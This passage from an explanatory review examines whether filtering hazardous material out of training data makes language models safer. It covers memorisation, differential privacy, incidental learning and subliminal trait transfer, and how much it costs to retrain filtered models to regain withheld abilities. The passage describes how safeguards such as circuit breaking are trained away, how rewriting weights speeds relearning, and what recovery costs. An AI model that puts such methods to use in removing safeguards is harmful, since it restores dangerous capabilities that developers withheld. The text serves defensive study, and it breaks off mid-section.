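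In the version with one billion weights, the memorised passages became noticeably easier to predict than the others within the first 1 per cent of training. For the frequent passages, updates from other text kept pushing the weights away from the memorised continuation, and repetition restored it. Such updates interfered little with the rare passages, which may explain how a model can retain text that appeared only a few times in its training. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because the researchers studied just 32 passages of each kind and simulated training steps instead of replaying the original ones. The test for memorisation is also fragile, since between 10 and 20 per cent of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised failed it, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

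Eichin and colleagues note earlier evidence that most verbatim memorisation involves text that occurs many times. The long-tail theory does not explain this, because a passage with a hundred copies is not a singleton. The copies also do not help in the way that a hundred different patients would, because they all contain the same irrelevant details, which therefore do not average out. Much of the verbatim memorisation in language models is therefore probably unnecessary for accuracy, and developers could prevent a good deal of it by deleting duplicates.

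### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits excess memorisation directly. It guarantees that including any one training example changes the probability of any result of training by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. *VaultGemma* reports ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of training text, so the factor is at most about 7.4. The team combined about 518,000 sequences in every update to keep the added noise from also obscuring general patterns.

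The guarantee covers a sequence, not a person or a fact. Some documents could appear in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate example. By the usual rule, the values of ε for the copies add up, so the factor for a document with seven copies could be as high as e^14, about 1.2 million, which is almost no formal protection. The team still found no memorised text in its tests.

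Feldman's theory predicts that differential privacy will reduce accuracy most on rare cases, since a model with a small ε cannot memorise individual labels. VaultGemma's results fit this prediction. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, it scored 46 per cent, against 49 for the comparable Gemma 3 model. On TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of particular facts, it scored 11 per cent against 40. The team estimates that VaultGemma is roughly five years behind ordinary models overall.

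A model that has not learned a fact may also state a false one. In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, reported that privately trained models do this more often. They further trained GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, on more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then asked it to write articles on 124 AI topics, most of them too recent for its original training data, and used another model to check each claim:

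| Further training | Correct claims (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 37.7 |
| With ε = 16 | 33.8 |
| With ε = 8 | 31.6 |
| None | 32.9 |

At ε = 8, the model did no better than if it had not been trained on the articles. The drop at ε = 16 could be due to chance, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims at that setting. Private training left the model's earlier knowledge intact. When Ramesh and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared, a privately trained model learned it only after it had appeared several times. Under stricter privacy settings, the model did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tried. For private pretraining, they used VaultGemma, which was less factually accurate than ordinary Gemma models.

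Methods less demanding than differential privacy can reduce memorisation, but they offer no guarantee. The VaultGemma team found that memorisation had fallen from one ordinary Gemma generation to the next, and attributed this to changes in design and training. Eichin and colleagues disrupted memorised passages in a finished model by altering a small set of influential weights. Methods like these, along with removing duplicates from the training data, are a reasonable choice for a developer who wants a model to stop reciting newspaper articles. A hospital that must protect every patient has a stronger case for differential privacy. It should then check how the model performs on rare conditions, because an average score can hide large losses there.

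### Memorised examples and general skills

Memorisation matters most for privacy and copyright, where the harm comes from a particular text, such as a patient's address or a chapter of a novel. Most dangerous skills are more general. A model trained on thousands of documents that describe similar procedures can learn how to culture bacteria without being able to reproduce any of the documents.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) demonstrated this separation on a small scale in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They invented a language of 60 words in six categories, with a rule for the order of the categories. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode one six-word sentence. A model that has learned the rule perfectly but has memorised no training sentences needs 20.9 bits. Any lower figure must come from memorising training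 sentences.

The smallest of their three models stayed close to 20.9 bits for both familiar and new sentences throughout a million training steps. It learned the rule with little sign of memorising sentences. The larger models also learned the rule early, but later went below 20.9 bits on familiar sentences and became worse at new ones. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the view of Morris and colleagues that models memorise first and generalise once they run out of capacity. But Eichin and colleagues found a lot of memorisation in Pythia before it had finished learning basic grammar. Whether models memorise or generalise first probably depends on the data, but the smallest model shows that a general skill can be learned without memorising examples.

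The sceptics' second argument is therefore a serious objection to promising that an accurate model will retain nothing personal, but not to leaving hazardous subjects out of training. Brown's theorem applies only to examples from the task the model must perform well. If a developer excludes virology and does not need the model to be accurate about it, the theorem does not imply that the model must store anything from virology papers.

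Differential privacy is a poor substitute for filtering, because it doesn't stop a model from learning a dangerous method that many documents describe. It might keep out a hazardous detail that appears in only one paper, but it would also keep out harmless facts that are equally rare.

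## Do models acquire abilities nobody chose to teach them?

Leaving virology papers out of the training data makes a model safer only if the model cannot learn virology from the rest of the data. Models sometimes acquire abilities their developers did not intend to teach them. This incidental learning has two possible explanations. The filter may have missed traces of the subject, in which case a better filter would solve the problem. Or the model may infer the missing knowledge from material the developer meant to keep, which a filter that removes only the subject itself cannot prevent.

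### French in an English dataset

The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained it on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and removed pages that were not in English. When they ran a language detector on the remaining 40 gigabytes of text, they found only 10 megabytes of French, about one part in 4,000. Some of this French was inside English pages. One page quotes a speaker who prefers the French "parfum" to the word "perfume", and another explains what a French question means.

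The researchers then gave GPT-2 some pairs of English and French sentences and asked it to translate a new sentence. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. Such systems typically learned from about 500 times as much French as GPT-2 did. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It could partly read French but hardly write it, as one would expect of a model that writes good English but was trained on very little French.

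Rathi and Radford cite this result as a reason to filter single tokens instead of whole documents.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for similar scraps in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. PaLM translates well, although its developers did not set out to give it translated examples. The search covered 44 languages, each paired with English:

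1. A program identified the language of every token, and the researchers kept each piece of text that contained a run of English and a run of another language.
2. They split these pieces into sentences and used a second model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers, whatever their language.
3. For each sentence in the language with fewer sentences, they found the closest match in the other language, and kept the pair if the two were close enough.

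They found more than 30 million translated pairs across all 44 languages, although only 0.34 per cent of the pieces contained any. The pairs were good. A translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs scored 37.3, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number from a standard collection.

To find out how much these pairs mattered, Briakou and her co-authors trained smaller models from scratch. They removed the translations first, then other text that mixed languages, then everything else that was not in English, replacing what they removed so that the amount of data stayed the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

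| Training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No text that mixes languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up about 0.5 per cent of the training data, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model hardly needed them. Even when trained on supposedly English text alone, it kept 72 per cent of its score, while the smaller one kept 9 per cent.

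Briakou and colleagues suggest two reasons. The language detector missed some foreign text, and a larger model may learn more from what remained. A larger model may also make better use of resemblances between languages, which is consistent with the English-only model being able to translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. This second explanation is closer to inference than to learning from leftover text, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

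This result also conflicts with the studies of medicine and virology, in which filtering became more effective as models grew. The difference may be due to the subject matter. A reader of English can guess that the Spanish "información" means "information", but can tell little about what a drug treats from its name. If so, a filter is most likely to become less effective as models grow when the excluded subject closely resembles something the model is allowed to learn.

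### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave many documents that together imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer such a fact during training and use it later, when none of the evidence is in the prompt. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning.

In one task, the researchers invented a label such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of how far and in what direction the city lies from others, for example that it is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No single statement identifies Paris. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which of the two is right. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added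 random errors to the distances.

The researchers trained each model on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use the answer to choose a food commonly eaten there, giving the correct option a probability of 57 per cent when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

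The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so their output showed no sign of an inference. The inference probably happened during training, because GPT-3.5 failed at the task when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead.

Models did worse on harder tasks. Those trained on the inputs and outputs of hidden arithmetic functions could often write down a simple one, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They were barely better than the baseline at applying one hidden function to the result of another. When the training examples came from two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but usually got it wrong. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Models have improved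 a lot since then, so this conclusion offers little reassurance about current ones.

A more lasting limitation is that GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris. Once it connected the new label to the city, it could draw on that earlier training. A model never trained on text about Paris might have worked out the coordinates, but it could not have named the food. The experiment is good evidence that deleting one link between two well-covered topics may not keep a model from connecting them, but much weaker evidence that a model could reconstruct a whole subject.

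### Does inference grow with scale?

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein's group gave to both. But the two models may differ in design and training methods as well as size, so this comparison cannot show that size is the cause.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison more carefully. People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales. To test whether language models do the same, the researchers invented eight items with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that close relatives shared more properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the models' ordinary training text. One item also had a property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative.

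The models came to assign a higher probability to the property in the close relative than to the properties of distant ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, so the models had inferred the family tree from them. With the same added data, however, the effect weakened as models grew from 70 million to 7 billion weights. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise each fact separately and depend less on finding the pattern. The effect was stronger in models trained on more ordinary text beforehand.

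In this experiment, increasing a model's size and increasing its training data have opposite effects. Developers usually increase both together, so it is unclear whether the largest models infer more from their training data than smaller ones do.

Inferences can also be wrong. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) traces sound inference and false statements to the same mechanism, which associates facts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. A model trained on material about a virus's relatives, but not on papers about the virus itself, may infer that they all behave alike. The inference will sometimes be right, but anyone relying on it would still have to check it, which is harder than reading the answer in a paper.

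### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from such text even when the text has nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
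2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

When Nief's group repeated this with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent at the best setting with the model's default instructions.

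The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights in some direction, and learning to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights the same way, whatever those outputs are about. Cloud's group found no such transfer between models with different starting weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition is not strict, but that transfer is far weaker without it. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, whose teachers had no such preference. For small Pythia models, the table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and how large the rise typically was among those students:

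| Teacher and student | Students above every control (per cent) | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

Nief's group regards the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and largely disappeared when they changed the model's instructions between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the full explanation. The effect's sensitivity to instructions still makes it an unreliable way for a trait to spread.

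The number lists were also more closely related to the animal than they looked. Tang's group replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another family, OLMo. At least part of the trait was therefore in how often the teacher chose each number, which no filter for mentions of animals could detect. Two other groups had already found that preferences can pass even between different families of models through ordinary text that researchers had screened.

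A developer can respond by tracking which model wrote the training text and what that model was like, as well as what the text is about. The danger to a policy of withholding knowledge seems limited so far, because these experiments passed on preferences, not skills or new knowledge such as virology. The student model already knew what a wolf was and only had to mention wolves more often.

### Does a narrow skill need broad training?

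A developer who wants a model to learn only one task could skip filtering and train on that task alone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case where this fails. Their networks take 64 random binary digits and four switches as input. Each switch selects four of the digits, and the network must output whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches are on, it must do this for all 16 selected digits together.

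The combined task is very hard to learn directly because knowing 15 of the 16 digits still gives only an even chance of getting the right answer. Of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, usually within 200 million examples. The networks probably solved the four simple tasks first and then combined the answers.

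This may help explain why the best models in so many fields are general. But the extra training in this experiment covered only the four parts of the target skill, so it was much narrower than a web crawl. The result suggests that a narrow model needs the prerequisites of its task, which for most tasks are far fewer than all the subjects people write about. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

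AlphaFold and protein language models also work well without any training on prose. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that mid-sized language models with specialised training and carefully filtered data often match or beat far larger ones. This finding is weaker evidence for training on one subject alone, because many specialised language models start as general models and receive extra training in their field. Narrow training probably works best when a task has its own kind of data, such as data on proteins or road traffic. A coding assistant needs much broader knowledge because it has to understand requests in ordinary English about payrolls, hospitals or games.

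The alternative is to train a general model and cut it down afterwards. Michaud's group trained networks on two unrelated sets of the digit tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one of them. In many networks, the two skills shared neurons. Even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the skill they wanted to keep, a little more training could often bring back part of the other. Results varied with the random starting weights. Further training on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, removed the other skill more thoroughly.

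They found a similar problem when they tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to a specialist in the programming language Python. After some retraining, it made no difference whether they had deleted the parts that seemed least useful for Python or parts chosen at random. The method had evidently not found a separate set of neurons for Python. Gradient routing is meant to create that separation during training.

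Cutting down the general model still gave better results than training a Python model from scratch, for a given model size and amount of new data. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the general model, but a company that can download one for free doesn't pay that cost, so it has a financial incentive to start from a model that has already learned much besides Python. Michaud's group did not test how much of Llama's other knowledge remained after the cuts.

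### Better filters or wider ones

Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge, in practice, from harmless data that has passed a filter. Most of the incidental learning documented so far probably comes from traces of relevant material that developers missed in the training data, such as the 10 megabytes of French in GPT-2's data and the 30 million translations in PaLM's. The clearest cases of models inferring facts missing from their training data come from datasets that researchers built for the purpose, with thousands of hints about each fact.

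The experiments with medicine also suggest that models have been poor at inferring a whole subject they weren't taught. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept nearly all their biology but scored close to chance on medical exams. They should have scored higher if they could work out much medicine from biology. However, these models were small, and a far more capable one might do better.

A more precise filter can make it easier for a model to infer what was removed. The filter takes out the dangerous passages but keeps the science around them, and the model may be able to work out the missing facts from that science, much like the missing name of City 50337. A developer who worries about this can widen the filter to cover the supporting material too. This can be very effective. In Michaud's digit task, networks that lacked the four simple skills failed to learn the combined one even from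 two billion direct examples of it. But the prerequisites of virology include much of cell biology. Removing that material would barely affect a customer-service model, but a research assistant for biologists would lose much of its value.

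## Does missing information mean missing ability?

A model that finishes training without knowledge of virology can still gain it later, from further training or from a paper a user pastes into the prompt. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to give it an ability its developer withheld. Several groups have measured tamper resistance in filtered models since 2025, and they disagree about what the measurements mean.

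### Filtered models under further training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the effects of filtering last. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, about 8 per cent of the main training data. A looser version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

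They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a four-option quiz on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and filtering had not noticeably reduced their general knowledge.

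The researchers then trained the models further on about 24,000 papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove. After 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved, but O'Brien wrote in a forum post that they were still "well below the no-filtering baseline".

For comparison, the researchers gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal state when a forbidden topic comes up. A small amount of further training on the papers brought this model back to the level of the unfiltered model without the safeguard. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, so a company that adapted such a model to its own documents might remove the safeguard by accident. Training on the same Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' scores.

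Other safeguards added after the main training are similarly fragile. Casper and colleagues report that the designers of these safeguards often claim they can resist thousands of examples of hostile training, but outside testers usually defeat even the best within several hundred steps. This is a reason to wait for outside tests of filtering too.

Filtering seems to withstand retraining only when the unwanted ability depends on specific knowledge. O'Brien's group also attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs little precise knowledge to insult someone or attempt a harmful request.

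They also tried teaching the models false biology, using papers that another model had rewritten with errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' quiz scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them to guess better. A higher score on such a quiz is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned real biology.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

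Filtering protects much less when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts.

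Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the topic wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the abstract.

This experiment mainly tested reading comprehension, because the model received a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. A real project would require finding many documents, judging which to trust and applying them together. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody has directly tested whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a filtered model with a search tool would be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one,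 though we don't know by how much.

The same weakness can be an advantage when a model stays on its developer's servers. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, suggests that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. Vaccine researchers would then get the help they need from the same model everyone else uses.

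### Information and the speed of relearning

A model with no information about a subject can still learn it quickly, even though the results with filtered models suggest otherwise. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a lack of mutual information does not by itself guarantee slow learning. Their counterexample was a one-weight model that held no information about its task but learned it in a single step.

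Another of their examples shows that two models can hold the same information and relearn at different speeds. Each model is a single number that starts at 0 and trains for ten steps, one example per step. Nine examples have the answer 0. The other has a secret answer, equally likely to be +1 or −1. At a training rate of 0.5, each step moves the number halfway to that example's answer.

If the secret example comes last, the number moves from 0 to 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine later steps each halve the number, so it ends at about 0.001 or −0.001. Either way, the sign of the number reveals the secret answer, so the number holds exactly 1 bit of information about that answer.

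Someone now trains the model on the secret example again at a rate of 0.1. The loss is half the squared distance from the answer, and each step multiplies it by 0.81. The table shows how many steps it takes to bring the loss down to 0.01, and adds the case where the developer filtered out the secret example:

| Position of the secret example | Size of the trace | Information about the answer | Loss before relearning | Steps to relearn |
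|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 12 |
| First | About 0.001 | 1 bit | 0.499 | 19 |
| Filtered out | 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 19 |

Moving the example from last to first adds seven steps without removing any information. Filtering it out removes the whole bit but adds no further steps. This illustration depends on storing the number exactly, since rounding it to two decimal places would erase the smaller trace.

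Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect of order in a language model with 160 million weights. They kept the amount of training on a task fixed but varied when it came in a longer run. The model generally relearned the task faster when that training came later, although they did not measure whether the information in the weights stayed the same.

### The same function in different weights

How quickly a model relearns also depends on which weights produce its behavior. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same outputs as weights of 1 and 6, because both products are 6. The outputs therefore contain the same information in both cases. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other one. For a small step, the change in the product is proportional to 2² + 3² = 13 for the first pair and 1² + 6² = 37 for the second, so the model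 initially learns nearly three times as fast with the second pair.

A large network can also compute the same function with many different sets of weights, and anyone who has the weights can switch between some of these sets with very little computing power. A guarantee of slow relearning must therefore hold for the version that relearns fastest among those an attacker can reach. A measure of information that is the same for every version can't be used to identify which ones relearn quickly.

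Rosati and colleagues tried this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model for 293 steps on nearly 1,200 questions from WMDP-Bio, then tested them on 100 other questions. They repeated this with each model rewritten into different weights that gave the same answers before training. The figures are average scores from three runs, in per cent:

| Model | Practised questions | New questions |
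|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rewriting the filtered model removed the whole gap between it and the unfiltered model on the practised questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model reversed the original order, making it learn more slowly than the filtered model as released. It typically took 225 steps to reach 60 per cent on those questions, while the filtered model took 150. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers allow for such rewriting.

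That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The table compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model that nobody sped up. An attacker could rewrite either one, and the fair comparison, by the researchers' own argument, is between the fastest version of each. The sped-up filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, although a gap that size could be due to chance with only 100 questions.

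The attack also differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained the model on scientific papers rather than quiz questions. Training on quiz questions can teach a model both biology and how to take the quiz. Rosati and colleagues also kept the questions that O'Brien's group had dropped as too easy to guess. The filtered model scored 45 per cent on new questions, about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer.

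Their results are stronger evidence against treating slow relearning as proof of ignorance, because the rewritten unfiltered model learned slowly even though its developers had withheld nothing from it. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether. Such resistance would be useful evidence even for a model whose weights stay private. But a developer could make a knowledgeable model look ignorant by rewriting its weights, so testers would have to try different versions of the weights before they trusted slow relearning as evidence.

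Rosati and colleagues also tried to erase two news topics from a small model. The model relearned the topics in 280 steps without rewriting and in 25 after rewriting, though they made this comparison only once. A general language model that had never practised the task took about 75 steps, while a network with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. General knowledge of language evidently made the topics easier to learn. A filtered model likewise keeps much of what it needs to learn the missing subject, including the ability to read scientific English.

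### Training a model to resist relearning

Developers could also train for slow relearning directly. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tested one such method, DETER, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting it.

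They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Weights | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

At the largest size, a standard unlearning method applied after training required only about 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering alone. DETER's advantage grew with every increase in size, with little loss of general performance. The main side effect was that the models did somewhat worse on biology than after filtering alone.

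Relearning still took little data in absolute terms. The 100,000 tokens that undid filtering are about the length of one novel, and the 2.09 million that undid DETER are 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data.

The effect of filtering lasted far longer in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models had not caught up after 305 million tokens. The difference probably comes mostly from how the two groups measured recovery. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer quiz questions. When Glarou and Jaggi tested models on medical questions, the DETER models also stayed behind the filtered ones throughout the attack, but they ended level with models trained by token filtering.

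A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi supports Rosati's main point. Training software keeps running averages of recent weight changes, and they normally kept separate averages for ordinary and reversed steps. When the two kinds of step shared their averages, the smallest model's loss on medical papers was 11 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.5 under the normal method. Yet both versions took about 1.6 times as many tokens to retrain as a model made with filtering alone, because nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. A model's performance at release is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to retrain.

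### Recovery costs in protein models

In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues measured how much money it costs to undo data filtering in protein language models. They used models of five sizes and compared four filters. The narrowest filter left out proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest left out all viral proteins and their close relatives. They then trained filtered models further on the sequences they had left out, and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

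The table gives the cost of restoring a model's ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins after the widest filter. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the prices assume a rented graphics processor at 4 dollars an hour:

| Weights | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 1 to 1.50 |
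| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 14 to 15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 47 to 79 |

The ability to predict the effects of mutations cost less to restore, roughly 16 to 23 dollars for the largest model. Larger models improved more with each step of further training, but they needed more data because they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The further training slightly worsened the models' predictions for other proteins.

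The trend with model size is encouraging for filtering, but recovery costs are still low. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective and does not last against someone with a modest budget and the relevant data. They trained each model only once and checked the largest at only four points during recovery, so the cost of recovery for that model is uncertain. They also left out the cost of finding the data, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

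### Which attacks count

No experiment can guarantee that a model cannot regain an ability, because the guarantee would have to cover every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably work better on their models than the ones they tried. EleutherAI describes the goal as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" and hopes that this is enough against people who have little data.

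By that more modest standard, a test needs to cover only the attacks that a realistic opponent would use. Rewriting the weights is one of them, because it takes little compute and no extra data. *Deep Ignorance* did not test this attack, but EleutherAI invited others to look for conditions under which filtering is less resistant than its own experiments suggest. Rosati's experiment is a good example of such a test, despite its gaps.

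### Steps, data or money

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of ten thousand steps on a *Deep Ignorance* model costs about 50 dollars in computing. A run of that length did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered level, so full recovery would cost more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more.

They expect data to be the harder part. WMDP's datasets and quizzes, which also cover other fields, cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. They suggest that a good collection of training documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that genuinely hazardous material would be even harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects best where the relevant documents are scarce and only an expert can tell good ones from bad, and much less where a public database already holds all the data,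 as with proteins.

Five of the ten *Deep Ignorance* researchers, including O'Brien and Casper, were more cautious in March 2026. They and other colleagues wrote that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for data would hinder an attacker. They wrote this before Rosati's paper, so it does not answer the argument about rewritten weights.

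An attacker who can assemble and check a good collection of hazardous papers probably already knows much of what the model would learn from them. Filtering would then mainly stop novices, who stand to gain most from a knowledgeable model. But one capable group could restore the missing knowledge and publish the new weights for novices to download. Casper and colleagues note that people have already shared thousands of open models with their safeguards trained away.

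### Tests far below frontier scale

The largest model in any of these studies has 6.9 billion weights and was less capable than other open models of its size. O'Brien's group trained it only until the unfiltered version scored 50 per cent on the original quiz. None of the studies tested whether a retrained model could help with a real project.

The effect of model size also differs between experiments. Recovery became harder as protein models grew, and DETER's advantage over filtering increased. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell from 130,000 to 100,000 as models became nine times larger.

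The cost of recovery grew roughly in proportion to model size between the two largest protein models. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest would cost several thousand dollars. This is only a very rough guide to language models, but a cost like that would deter a curious individual and be a minor expense for a well-funded group.

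## Should developers limit what a model learns or what users can reach?

Leaving virology out of a model's training data makes the model less useful to attackers, but also to scientists developing vaccines. Some researchers would instead let one model learn nearly everything and limit how much of that knowledge each user can reach. This is closer to the original meaning of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline keeps a full passenger list, and the rule limits which clerks may print it.

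### The case for broad learning

Roland and colleagues describe a "dual-use dilemma". The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and the skills used to secure a computer network also help someone break into one. A developer with a single model for everyone must either offer such knowledge to legitimate users and people who would misuse it, or deny it to both.

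In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to explain the main weaknesses of national plans for responding to biological threats. The user might be a health official who wants to fix those weaknesses or an attacker who wants to exploit them. Both need the same answer, so no choice of training data can help the official without also helping the attacker. If the developer knows who is asking, it can limit access so that the official gets the answer and the attacker doesn't.

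Access limits are also easier to change. Developers must choose what to filter before training starts, when nobody knows which subjects will turn out to be dangerous or who will need them. If biologists later discover a new hazard, a developer that controls access can change the rules the same day, while one that relies on filtering must train a new model or try to make the old one unlearn the subject.

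But the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so this approach is only as safe as the controls around them.

### Least-privilege language models

Most existing controls act on a model's answers. Rauba and colleagues object that an attacker can keep trying until one fails. If each attempt produces the forbidden answer with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

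1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts succeed 63 per cent of the time.

An alternative, the least-privilege language model, restricts the computation that produces the answer. A monitor collects signals about each request, such as the prompt or the user's role. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level, *g*. An enforcer then runs the model with only the computation that this level allows. The stored weights stay the same, so the next request can run at a different level.

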